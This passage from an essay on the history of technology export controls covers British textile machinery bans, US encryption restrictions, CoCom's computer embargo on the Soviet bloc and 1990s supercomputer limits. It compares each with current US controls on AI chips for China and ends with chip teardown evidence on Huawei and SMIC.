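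An act of 1749 raised the penalty for recruiters to £500 and a year in prison for each worker. It also banned the export of tools for making wool and silk cloth. Acts passed between 1774 and 1786 extended the ban to machines for cotton, iron and steel, and to models and plans of them, according to an earlier notice in The Gazette. A customs officer who seized a tool received half of what it fetched at auction, and one who knowingly let it through lost his job and was fined £100.

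The scope was close to that of the American chip controls, which also cover goods, technical information and help from skilled people.

### Customs searches, licences and smuggling

In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) used the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the effort, to study how officials applied these laws between 1780 and 1843. He concluded that the policy became more self-contradictory and harder to enforce over time, "despite great ingenuity on the part of those responsible".

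To stop workers from leaving, officials had to identify them at the port, where a determined emigrant could lie about his trade. In January 1817, Samuel Mearbeck wrote to his mother that he had reached Boston with his cutlery tools. When American customs officers asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath, he quoted the satirist Samuel Butler's line that an oath belongs to the person who imposes it.

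In 1824 a parliamentary committee found it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop artisans who were set on leaving, under the existing laws or any new one. The committee also noted, in resolutions printed in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, that the laws had unintentionally kept some British workers abroad who wanted to come home but wrongly believed they would be punished. Parliament lifted the ban on artisans emigrating that year.

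The ban on exporting machines lasted until 1843. According to Hansard, William Gladstone, then president of the Board of Trade, told the House of Commons that August why customs officers couldn't enforce it. Britain taxed imports, so officers inspected incoming cargo and could seize contraband even after it had landed. It had no general system of export duties, so officers didn't inspect every outgoing crate. Exporters sent machines out in pieces, often through the coastal trade. If officers seized some of the pieces, they had to auction them. Few people wanted incomplete machines, so the original owner could buy the pieces back for a nominal sum and ship them again.

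Others used false labels. One exporter boasted of shipping 500 spiral cutters, which trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, as "chaff cutters", a farm tool. A witness told Parliament that he could export Edinburgh Castle by sending it out in parts, according to a Lords debate in Hansard.

Smuggling was cheap enough to be worthwhile. In an 1841 debate (Hansard, *exportation of machinery*), the Manchester MP Mark Philips read out a pamphlet by the machine-makers that put the smugglers' charge at 40 to 50% for bulky machines and 10 to 25% for small ones. Smuggling out all the machinery for a cotton mill cost 25% on average, so the ban worked like an export tax of about that rate. Shippers could insure against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog summary of Jeremy's article.

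The machine-makers wanted the ban repealed, so they had reason to make smuggling sound easy. Figures for the volume of smuggling are even less reliable. One MP who supported repeal told the Commons in 1843 that legal exports of machinery had reached £500,000 in the past year. He added, without giving any basis, that it was fair to assume smugglers had taken out twice as much.

Britain also had a licensing system. In 1825 another committee recommended letting the government approve exports of banned machines that seemed unlikely to hurt British manufacturers, and the Board of Trade handled the applications. A licence covered a certain quantity, which the exporter could send in instalments while keeping a running account. The machines travelled in parts, so customs officers found it very hard to check whether a shipment matched its licence. Some applicants thought it wise to appoint a trusted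 friend to manage the process. One exporter who was refused a licence told the official that he didn't mind, because the machine would leave the country within 24 hours anyway.

### Why Parliament gave up

By 1841, British workers were free to emigrate. Merchants could export steam engines and most machine tools without permission, and with a licence they could export the machines that prepared fibre for spinning, but exporting the spinning machines themselves was still banned. A foreign mill owner could therefore legally buy British preparatory machines and the tools to make spinning machines, and hire a British mechanic to build them. Philips said that Britain was exporting enough tools each year to equip eight or ten of its largest machine-making firms.

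The ban on machines also encouraged workers to leave. Hansard's *exportation of machinery* records that in 1826 the MP Joseph Hume presented petitions from Manchester machine-makers and their workers. Foreigners who were in the town to hire British workmen said they would stop if they could buy the machines. Patents also gave inventors a reason to break the ban. To profit from a banned machine on the continent, a British inventor could patent it there, but he then had to give a foreign firm drawings and often a model, which he could only send illegally.

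Meanwhile other countries were building their own machine industries, and Gladstone blamed the ban for this. Belgium's machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, a boom year, and averaged £146,000 a year in the years that followed. Gladstone was told that when Britain relaxed the ban for cotton machinery in 1842, machine-makers in Zurich gave up that business because Lancashire firms undercut them. Swiss mill owners were also ready to order flax machinery from Leeds, but would buy from France or Belgium if exporting it from Britain remained illegal.

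Gladstone also estimated what the ban still achieved. Foreign mills paid 20 to 30% more than British ones for machines of equal quality. If they could import British machines legally, they would still pay about 10% for transport and 10 to 15% in import duty, so he put their saving at 5 to 10%. According to opponents of repeal, machinery made up about 5% of the value of the finished goods. The ban therefore raised foreign manufacturers' costs by

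5% × (5 to 10%) = 0.25 to 0.5%

Defenders of the ban reasonably replied that the government could enforce it at the factory. Charles Hindley, an MP who spoke against the bill, said machine-makers could be made to hand in regular lists of what they had built. He pointed out that workers always knew which machines were for export, and so did their neighbours. Lord Stanhope proposed something similar in the House of Lords. Parliament never tried this, so the British case is better evidence about controls at the border than about controls in general. The Chip Security Act now before Congress is closer to Hindley's idea.

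### How spinning and weaving reached America

The dates when particular machines arrived abroad give a rough idea of how long the bans delayed their spread. The British dates in the table are patent years, except for the mule's, which is the year of invention. Rosenbloom's *The Industrial Revolution in the United States* (2025) reports the continental dates from notes by the economic historian Gregory Clark.

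| Machine | Britain | Continental Europe | United States | American lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | 1770 | 1772 | 1775 | 5 years |
| Water frame | 1769 | 1779 | 1790 | 21 years |
| Spinning mule | 1779 | 1799 | Failed attempt in 1783 | Unclear |
| Power loom | 1785 | Not given | 1814 | 29 years |

The jenny was a hand-powered machine on which one person could spin many threads at once. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) reports that Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774 and by the following March was petitioning Pennsylvania's assembly about the jenny he had built in Philadelphia. A local craftsman, Christopher Tully, built another, which included several improvements on the patented design. The five-year lag is weak evidence of the emigration ban's effect, because the ban applied only to foreign countries and Pennsylvania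 was still a British colony.

The water frame spun thread with pairs of rollers driven by a water wheel. In 1787 British customs officers stopped an attempt by Tench Coxe, a Philadelphia merchant, to smuggle out plans of it. Coxe obtained models by another route within a year, but they didn't lead to a working mill.

Samuel Slater brought the knowledge needed to build British textile machinery to the United States. He had served his apprenticeship in Derbyshire with Jedediah Strutt, a business partner of the water frame's inventor, Richard Arkwright. He decided to leave after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded another builder of textile machines, and he emigrated in 1789, at 21. The Providence merchants William Almy and Moses Brown were looking for someone with his experience. They made him a partner, and by 1790 they had a water-powered mill running. Local blacksmiths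 made the metal parts, relying on Slater's knowledge of the critical dimensions, gearing and settings, according to Clemson University's *The Spread of the Industrial Revolution*. The first workers were about ten children, with one adult supervisor.

The mule combined features of the other two spinning machines and made finer thread. Someone sent one from England to Philadelphia in 1783, when the design was four years old. Hague, who had already built a jenny, couldn't put it together. Jeremy concludes from this that a new machine was at first of little use without a mechanic who knew it, but that later improvements could arrive on paper once a country had adopted the technology.

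The first working power looms in the United States date from around 1814. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, had studied looms and obtained the design in Britain in 1810 and 1811. The company he founded began production in January 1815. The 29 years between Edmund Cartwright's 1785 power loom patent and the first American looms overstate how far America was behind, because Cartwright's loom worked badly and British mills adopted power looms in large numbers only after 1800.

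British engineers disagreed over how much a foreigner could learn from documents. London engineers led by Henry Maudslay told Parliament in the 1820s that the French could copy textile machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk replied that even a model wasn't enough and a copyist needed a full-size machine. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, said the French had English machines but had failed to get them working. Jeremy suspects that each side was generalising from its own workshops. Maudslay had pioneered precision tools for cutting metal, and a builder with such tools could do much more with a drawing.

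### How much of the delay came from the bans

The water frame took 21 years to reach the United States, so the British bans delayed it by at most that long, and the evidence suggests the delay they caused was much shorter. The machine reached continental Europe in ten years under the same laws. The United States also fought a war of independence during this period, and afterwards British mills could sell cloth there more cheaply than American mills could make it.

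James Watt's steam engine is a useful comparison because its makers sold it abroad openly. It came into use in Britain in the mid-1770s and had reached the continent by 1778, but the first American order came only in 1803. Americans had plenty of good sites for water power and little capital. Since even a machine they were free to buy arrived slowly, a long delay in the spread of a banned machine doesn't prove that the ban worked.

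Rosenbloom considers the British laws largely ineffective. He writes that getting the information was often easier than running the machines profitably in a country short of skilled labour and capital. He also says that in most cases a new British technology was in use overseas within ten years. The notes he cites give lags of 3, 4, 9, 10 and 20 years, so "most" is only just right. The 20-year lag, for the mule, would have mattered to a competitor, though the wars that began in 1792 may explain part of it.

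American cotton spinning lagged Britain's much more in scale than in time. In 1800 the United States had about 2,000 cotton spindles and Britain had 3.3 million. In 1807 New England's mills produced cloth worth only about 8% of what the country imported from Britain. The industry grew quickly after Congress stopped trade with Britain and France that December, which kept out British cloth and made American cotton cheap. *Transatlantic industrial revolution* (Jeremy, 1981) dates the spread of cotton-spinning machinery in America to the years from 1790 to 1812. By the 1880s the country had about a third as many spindles as Britain.

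### Encryption as a munition

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States listed strong encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. Exporting it required a licence from the State Department, which consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the eavesdropping and code-breaking service. The aim was to keep foreign communications readable to American intelligence.

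From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export software with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every possible value. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key, which Americans could use at home, has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez cracked a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and two larger computers. With the same equipment, a 128-bit key would have taken him more than 10²⁴ years.

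The methods behind strong encryption were already public. Three MIT researchers had described the best-known one, RSA, in a journal in 1978. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that used RSA to protect e-mail. Friends and volunteers put it on computer networks inside the United States, and copies soon appeared abroad. A team that included programmers in New Zealand and the Netherlands released the next major version in September 1992, using a cipher designed in Switzerland. American prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years over whether he had exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

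The rules treated printed books differently. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could export a cryptography textbook containing source code, the instructions that programmers write. When he asked about a floppy disk with the same code, the department said he needed a licence. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. In 1997 PGP's makers printed the code for a new version, which filled more than 6,000 pages, and shipped the books to Europe. More than 70 volunteers spent over 1,000 hours scanning and correcting the pages, and had an international version ready within a few months.

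As a graduate student at Berkeley in 1992, Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and learned that he would need to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government can't require a licence to publish it. A federal judge agreed with him, and in May 1999 so did two of three appeal judges. The full appeals court withdrew that decision to hear the case again, but the government changed the rules before it could, so the case never produced a binding appeals precedent. A judge had ruled against Karn in a similar case.

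The Clinton administration had already moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department in late 1996. In September 1999 it announced much wider changes, which took effect in January 2000. Companies could sell mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a one-time government review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of AI, describes the episode as a long debate that ended in the liberalisation of strong encryption.

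By then foreign companies had strong products of their own. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Web servers around the world could also use SSLeay, free software written in Australia in 1995.

The control did slow the use of strong encryption by ordinary people. For most of the 1990s American companies sold web browsers abroad with weak keys, and most customers used whatever came with the product. The NSA may have gained a great deal from this, though outsiders can't tell how much. In 2015, after the limits were lifted, researchers found that about a third of secure websites still accepted export-strength keys, which attackers could exploit to read traffic.

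### Comparing the two cases

| | British textile machines | American encryption software |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what carried the knowledge | Emigrant mechanics, smuggled parts, tools, drawings | Computer files, printed books, published research |
| What the receiver needed | A mechanic, metalworkers, power, capital, a market for cloth | A computer and a programmer |
| Time bought against a determined user | Between almost none and about 20 years, depending on the machine | Days or weeks for files, a few months for books |
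| What else it limited | Costs of foreign mills, by less each decade | Default security in products sold abroad |

The difference in time comes mostly from what the receiver needed. European volunteers could recreate PGP from paper because they could find their mistakes by running the code on a computer. Hague had the pieces of a mule and still couldn't assemble it.

*On Early Technology Transfer*, from the European industrial heritage network ERIH, describes the same difficulty in eighteenth-century France. The French government employed John Holker, an exile from near Manchester, to obtain tools and recruit English workers. Even skilled recruits often had trouble repeating what they had done at home, because the raw materials, tools and building methods were different.

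AI chips fall between textile machinery and encryption software. Knowledge of their architecture can spread much as encryption did, but a layout file is of little use in a factory it wasn't designed for, like the spinning mule that nobody in Philadelphia could assemble. Manufacturing the chips is closer to spinning cotton, but local blacksmiths could make the metal parts for Slater's machines, while no Chinese company can yet make an EUV machine for sale. The United States also has allies enforcing its controls, which Britain did not.

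### The problem of choosing cases

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which argues that regulation probably wouldn't delay AI's economic effects for several decades, cites Jeremy's 1977 article as evidence that Britain failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its technology. Jeremy's main conclusion is narrower, that the government couldn't enforce its policy. An unenforceable ban can still delay a rival by several years, and the textile dates don't rule out that this one did.

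Both controls ended in repeal, which biases the sample. Governments tend to repeal controls that have stopped working, and historians get most of their evidence from the debates over repeal. Controls that work leave much less evidence. To argue that controls can work, one could point to China, which kept the secret of silk-making for many centuries, or to the Byzantine Empire, which guarded the recipe for its weapon Greek fire so closely that nobody knows it today. ERIH gives the more ordinary example of porcelain. Saxony began making it at Meissen in 1710, and knowledge of the process reached France only in the 1730s.

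The surviving records are themselves biased. Most of what Parliament heard about smuggling came from the committees of 1824, 1825 and 1841, where free-trade campaigners were prominent. Hindley complained in 1843 that the 1841 committee's membership had determined its conclusion in advance. Jeremy's use of Board of Trade files partly corrects for this, but officials who had to administer an unpopular law also had reasons to call it unenforceable.

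Whether the controls succeeded also depends on which aim they are judged against. If the aim was to stop the spread, they failed, because every machine in the table eventually left Britain. If it was to stay ahead for ten years, the controls look successful for the water frame's spread to America and the mule's spread to Europe. A fair assessment would set the aim in advance and include every control from a given period, even forgotten ones.

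Comparing technologies under the same control avoids some of these problems. British law treated the spinning jenny and the spinning mule almost alike, but the jenny reached the continent in about two years and the mule took twenty. Most of that difference must therefore come from the machines, the buyers and the wars of the 1790s.

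## Western controls on computers for the Soviet bloc

Unlike Britain with its textile machines, the United States had allies when it tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. From 1949 to 1994, a group of Western governments, later joined by Japan, ran a common embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Computers and chipmaking equipment became one of CoCom's main concerns, which makes it the closest precedent for the controls on China. It is also the best-measured precedent, because American intelligence analysts spent years estimating how far Soviet computers lagged behind Western ones.

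### How the embargo worked

By the end, CoCom's 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Their officials met in Paris and kept the discussions secret. No treaty bound the member countries. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that wanted to play down their trade restrictions.

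The members agreed on lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each government enforced the lists through its own licensing system. A government that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception, and during the détente of the 1970s members made thousands of requests a year. The Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. The sale probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

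American law went further than the common rules. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, point out that only the United States controlled re-exports, and so restricted what a foreign buyer could later do with a machine. Until the mid-1980s, it was also the only member with laws against exporting know-how, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* (1984).

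The emphasis on know-how came from the Bucy Report, a 1976 study for the Pentagon, which argued that the ability to design and manufacture a product mattered more than the product itself. In July 1984 the other CoCom members accepted much of this argument. They agreed to let the Soviet bloc buy computers 50% more powerful than before, and most personal computers without restriction, but widened the embargo on the designs and blueprints for making computers.

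### Copying and buying

In 1981 a KGB officer whom the French code-named Farewell gave them documents on how the Soviet Union obtained Western technology. The Pentagon published much of their contents in a white paper in September 1985. The paper named no author, but Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told a recipient in a covering letter, since declassified, that he might find its "graphics and style familiar" (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, 1985).

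The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) oversaw Soviet weapons development. It collected requests from the defence ministries, set a maximum price for each and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence or the trade ministry. It set aside about half a billion rubles a year for this, then worth roughly $1.4 billion. One request was for documents, dated 1974 or later, on three models of IBM's 370 computer. Another was for an American machine that tested memory chips, with a price limit of 4.5 million rubles. Soviet agents got the tester, and engineers copied its design. From 1976 to 1980 the agencies filled more than 3,500 requests and brought in about 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents.

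A separate programme under the trade ministry bought production equipment in larger numbers, including more than 2,500 pieces for making microelectronics. In *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the CIA estimated that the chipmaking equipment the Soviets had obtained could, if combined, meet all their military's needs for high-quality chips. This was an estimate of capacity, not actual output.

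Much of this trade ran through front companies. Richard Mueller, a West German, used more than 75 of them. In 1983 he tried to deliver seven VAX computers, an American model useful for designing chips. Swedish and West German officials seized many of the goods, but some had already reached the Soviet Union.

The largest copying project was the Ryad series of mainframes, which the Soviet Union and its allies modelled on IBM's System/360 and then System/370. *Minding the Gap*, a history thesis (Cappiello, 2010), traces the project to a 1967 Soviet decision to import foreign computer technology and cut back on domestic designs. Copying IBM's architecture saved research money and let Soviet users run IBM's software, but it also tied Soviet engineers to machines that IBM was about to replace.

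### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

In the best-known violation of the controls, the Soviet Union obtained the accurate milling machines it needed to copy quiet American submarine propellers. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, agreed to supply four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed about 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). The Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg supplied the control computers and software, and its specialists installed them in Leningrad. Toshiba Machine sold four smaller machines two years later.

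CoCom banned the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more axes at once, and the large machines had nine. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a simpler two-axis model for use in a civilian plant in Leningrad, and Kongsberg labelled its equipment "spare parts". Lind and Mastanduno report that Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling similar machines.

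The sale became public in 1987. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more, and Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Japan also made its export controls much stricter, according to the National Academies. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. The wide range suggests that nobody could measure the damage. Soviet submarines had also started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

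Eight machines could make enough propellers because a navy needs few propellers. But a country that wants to use chips widely needs millions of them, and making them takes whole factories of equipment.

### What the CIA measured

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*, a secret assessment from March 1985 that is now declassified, compares the date when an American company first delivered a product with the date when the Soviet Union delivered a civilian equivalent. The analysts expected the results to apply to military computers as well.

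| Product | American lead, in years | An example from the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 | The Soviets were sampling 64-kilobit chips in the early 1980s. By 1985 American and Japanese firms were producing 256-kilobit ones |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 | The K580 copied Intel's 8080A five years later |
| Minicomputers | 4 to 6 | The SM-4 copied a model from Digital Equipment Corporation |
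| Mainframes | 7 to 8 | Both generations of Ryad lagged IBM by about this much |
| Software | 5 to 10 | Large programs with many users |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 | The first American model shipped in 1976, and analysts expected no Soviet one before 1985 |
| Fast magnetic disks | About 10 or more | A 200-megabyte drive came about ten years after IBM's |

The CIA matched nine American microprocessors with their Soviet copies, which appeared an average of about five years after the originals. The shortest lag was three years, for the Intel 3002, while the Intel 8086 took six years to copy and the Motorola 10800 took seven. The lag also seems to have grown, from an average of four years for the four copies that appeared between 1977 and 1979 to six years for the five that appeared between 1981 and 1983. Part of that increase is an artefact, because Intel introduced the first microprocessor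 only in 1971, so an early copy couldn't have been very late.

A Soviet team needed one to four years to take a microprocessor apart, work out its design and reproduce it. The copies weren't exact, because engineers had to adapt each American design to Soviet factories, just as SMIC's customers have to rework a layout drawn for TSMC. Software was much easier to reproduce, since anyone who got hold of a program could copy it at once.

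Many Soviet designs also split one processor across several chips, even when they used a type of transistor for which Western companies considered splitting uneconomic. CIA analysts took this as a sign of weak manufacturing, which is probably also why Huawei's Ascend 950 has two smaller dies instead of one large one.

The gap in quantity was much wider than the gap in time. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA, working from fragmentary information, estimated that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or between 60,000 and 600,000. American manufacturers said they had learned much of what they knew about yield from their huge production runs, which quickly showed them which steps caused most rejects. Soviet factories made too few chips to learn this way.

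The CIA estimated that including quantity and quality in the comparison would have lengthened the American lead by several years, and by about four for mainframes. Yet the agency thought that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its high-priority military and civilian projects, while other users, including its East European allies, would have to wait. This was a poor result for CoCom if the aim was to keep computers out of the most important weapons programmes, but a better one if the aim was to limit how widely the Soviet economy could use them.

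### A factory bought whole

The Soviet Union once bought a complete factory from Japan for making plated-wire memory, which stores data on wires coated with a thin magnetic film. The memory was expensive, at about a dollar per bit, but it kept its contents without power and withstood radiation. The United States had used it in the guidance computers of its Polaris and Poseidon missiles.

The Japanese supplier handed over the factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, in December 1976, with enough documentation for the Soviets to build more like it. The contract called for 120 million bits a year, more than the company's plants in Japan could make. In its first 18 months the factory made fewer than eight million bits, less than 5% of the 180 million it would have made at the contracted rate.

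The CIA assessment attributes the failure to poor-quality Soviet metals rather than to the Japanese equipment. The declassified text conceals the source of this explanation, who may have had a reason to defend the equipment. New factories also start slowly everywhere, though rarely this slowly. If the explanation is right, the buyers failed because one ordinary material wasn't good enough, even though they had the design, the machines and the instructions.

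The technology was also on its way out. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory in the same year that it delivered the factory.

### Controls or central planning

The Soviet Union never caught up in computers, but CoCom's defenders can credit the embargo for this only if they show that the country would have done better without it.

The CIA's assessment lists nine reasons for the Soviet lag, and export controls aren't among them. Central planners couldn't respond quickly when a design changed, so parts for new products were often scarce. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had already done. Managers had production quotas to meet and little to gain from taking risks with a new product. Design institutes worked apart from factories, so a product sometimes had to be redesigned before a factory could make it. Officials also worried that computers might help opponents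 of the regime. The other reasons were quarrels between ministries, poor customer service, an emphasis on quotas over quality, and a late start in using computers to design and make computers.

The list is strong evidence that the Soviet system would have lagged even without controls, but it does little to show that controls had no effect. The analysts were describing the problems of an industry that had always worked under an embargo, and they may have taken the embargo for granted. Elsewhere in the assessment they wrote that Western factories or detailed production know-how would narrow particular gaps, at least for a time, which implies that withholding them made a difference. CoCom may also have been partly responsible for chip designers' poor access to computers, since the VAX was on its control list.

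In *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a US National Academies panel that reviewed the intelligence in 1987 put the Soviet lag at about five to ten years for most dual-use technology and found no sign that the gap was closing. The panel thought that copying dense chips was generally unproductive, because success depended more on the copier's factories than on anything visible in the chip. American companies had found that even their own foreign subsidiaries, with full access to the process and equipment, took a long time to reproduce a product in quantity. This fits Gilli and Gilli's argument that stolen designs are of little use without the industry to support them.

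The panel also thought that copying may have kept the Soviet Union behind, or even widened the gap, by tying it to Western technology that was already out of date. Cappiello makes a similar argument about the 1967 decision. She thinks that Soviet computing seriously challenged the West in the late 1950s, and that the state then abandoned much of its own work to reverse-engineer Western models, which the embargo kept scarce. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". It is uncertain whether Soviet designs would have kept pace, because the factories that struggled to copy IBM's machines would have had to build those too.

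Some estimates give controls more credit. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that they accounted for two to five years of the American lead in electronics. Mountain had an obvious interest in crediting the controls, but the economist Philip Hanson, who did not, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. According to the white paper that Gates circulated, Soviet agencies filled only about a third of the VPK's requests each year, which also suggests that the embargo had some effect.

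American officials also disagreed about whether the gap was closing. Using the Farewell documents, the Pentagon calculated that Soviet purchases and theft had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years a decade later. In 1985 the CIA also put the lead in microprocessors at 4 to 6 years, but expected it to grow. Both assessments can be right, because a country starting far behind can catch up quickly by copying simple chips, then fall back as chips get more complex. The white paper predicted this, because engineers copying chips would soon have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections. Intel's 8080A had a few thousand transistors, while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion.

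The effects of the embargo and of central planning are hard to separate because all the embargo's targets were communist countries with planned economies. The Yerevan factory comes close to a case of planning without the embargo, since the Soviets bought it openly and it still failed. Bulgaria had a planned economy and faced the same embargo, but it was making large disk drives about four years before the Soviet Union, so at least part of the Soviet delay had another cause. The history of CoCom doesn't show how an embargo would affect a country with many competing private firms.

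### How China differs

Many Chinese firms sell abroad. Soviet computers were rarely exported, even to the rest of the Eastern bloc, according to Galeev and Sastry. Chinese companies make about 80% of the solar cells sold on export markets and dominate the battery industry, so they have long experience of turning foreign technology into products that customers choose. Exports also bring in money and complaints from demanding customers, which Soviet factories lacked.

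China can also hire people the Soviet Union couldn't. Only a few American engineers defected, among them Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, who became important figures in Soviet computing. China has engineers who trained at foreign universities and chip companies, and it recruits more.

Soviet agencies also wasted much of what they obtained. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist company and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all try to buy the same IBM computer, sometimes outbidding one another. Chinese companies and local governments have also stockpiled AI chips inefficiently, but Beijing is trying to coordinate them.

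China can use trade to retaliate against export controls. According to Lind and Mastanduno, CoCom's members did at most 10% of their trade with the Warsaw Pact, while China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China also supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and graphite, and has restricted exports of such minerals in response to American controls. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* argues that the embargo on the communist countries succeeded partly because they chose to trade little with the West.

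Another advantage of CoCom over the present controls was that its decisions applied to all members at once. The United States has instead negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan separately, and Chinese chipmakers used the months between the American announcement and the allies' own rules to stockpile DUV machines.

These differences suggest that controls will hold China back less than they held back the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union could buy chipmaking equipment from many Western firms through front companies, while an EUV machine is too large and too dependent on ASML's engineers for anyone to smuggle and run secretly. So far, Huawei's estimated lag of three to four years is only slightly shorter than the Soviet lag in microprocessors. Its relative output is probably larger, if Epoch AI is right that Huawei makes up to 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The Soviet Union made between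 0.1% and 1% as many microprocessors as the non-communist world.

### Limits on supercomputers in the 1990s

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia. They share a list of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself which exports to allow. The United States continued to restrict exports of fast computers to countries such as Russia and China under its own rules.

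American officials rated computers by their estimated speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and companies needed a licence to export any computer above a set limit. In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four groups and raised the limits for most of them. The government issued 395 licences in fiscal 1995 and 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls*, a review by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. Exporters now had to check their customers themselves, and their reports to the government were incomplete.

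Ordinary computers soon overtook the new limits as well. In 1999 Apple ran a television advertisement with tanks surrounding its Power Mac G4, a desktop machine fast enough to fall under the rules for some buyers. The government kept raising the level at which a civilian buyer in Russia or China needed a licence:

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
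| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in just over six years. The January 2001 increase was the President's sixth revision, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). IT World Canada reported that the Bush administration justified the next increase by predicting that companies would sell large numbers of computers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, and that other countries would sell them if American companies couldn't.

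In 2000, GAO auditors told Congress that the administration had never clearly defined "widely available" and "uncontrollable", the terms on which it had based an earlier increase in the limits (GAO testimony). GAO's 2002 review found the latest increase inadequately justified too. But GAO also called the old controls ineffective and MTOPS an "outdated and invalid" measure, because any country could link many slower computers into a cluster. James Lewis makes the same point about clusters in CEPA's *H200*, a 2026 essay critical of the current chip controls.

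In November 2010 China's Tianhe-1A became the fastest supercomputer in the world. The National University of Defense Technology had built it mainly from thousands of Intel and Nvidia processors.

Ordinary chips have already overtaken a fixed limit again. The limit that BIS set for accelerators in October 2023 also covered the RTX 4090, an Nvidia card for video games, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. So far BIS has kept the limit unchanged and instead allows H200 exports through case-by-case review.

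## How know-how and parts have reached Chinese chipmakers

Like the Soviet Union, Chinese companies have obtained foreign chip technology by theft, through front companies and by open purchase. They have also hired experienced foreign engineers. Hiring an engineer who has run a manufacturing process has much more lasting value than buying a shipment of finished dies, because the engineer can teach others to run the process, while each die can be used in only one product.

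### How a teardown shows who made a chip

Huawei rarely says who manufactures its accelerators, so the best evidence comes from teardowns. An analyst buys a chip, strips away the package and photographs the dies, whose markings often show who designed or manufactured them. The analyst then cuts thin slices through the transistors and measures their dimensions under an electron microscope. A foundry's process fixes many of these dimensions for every customer, so the analyst can use them to identify the foundry even when the markings don't show it.

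*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares two phone processors, one made with SMIC's N+3 process and the other with TSMC's N6, which has about the same density. The gates of neighbouring transistors are 57 nm apart in both. But SMIC's standard cells, the small blocks engineers use to build a design, are 228 nm high, while TSMC's are 240 nm. SMIC also places the electrical contact for each gate directly over the active part of the transistor, while TSMC places it to one side.

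Memory is easier to trace because manufacturers mark their dies with part numbers and their packages with date codes. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung memory in one version of Huawei's phone. In another, they found both Samsung memory and memory from China's CXMT, packaged in the 45th week of 2025.

Teardowns have corrected both underestimates and overestimates of what SMIC can make. In 2023 the Canadian research firm TechInsights examined the Kirin 9000s, a new Huawei phone processor. Features on the die pointed to SMIC, and its dimensions were between those of SMIC's 14 nm process and those of a 5 nm one, so TechInsights concluded that SMIC had reached 7 nm. When Huawei then sold a laptop with a 5 nm-class processor, many people assumed that SMIC had made that too. According to Tom's Hardware, TechInsights found that TSMC had made it and dated its packaging to late August 2020, two weeks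 before TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei.

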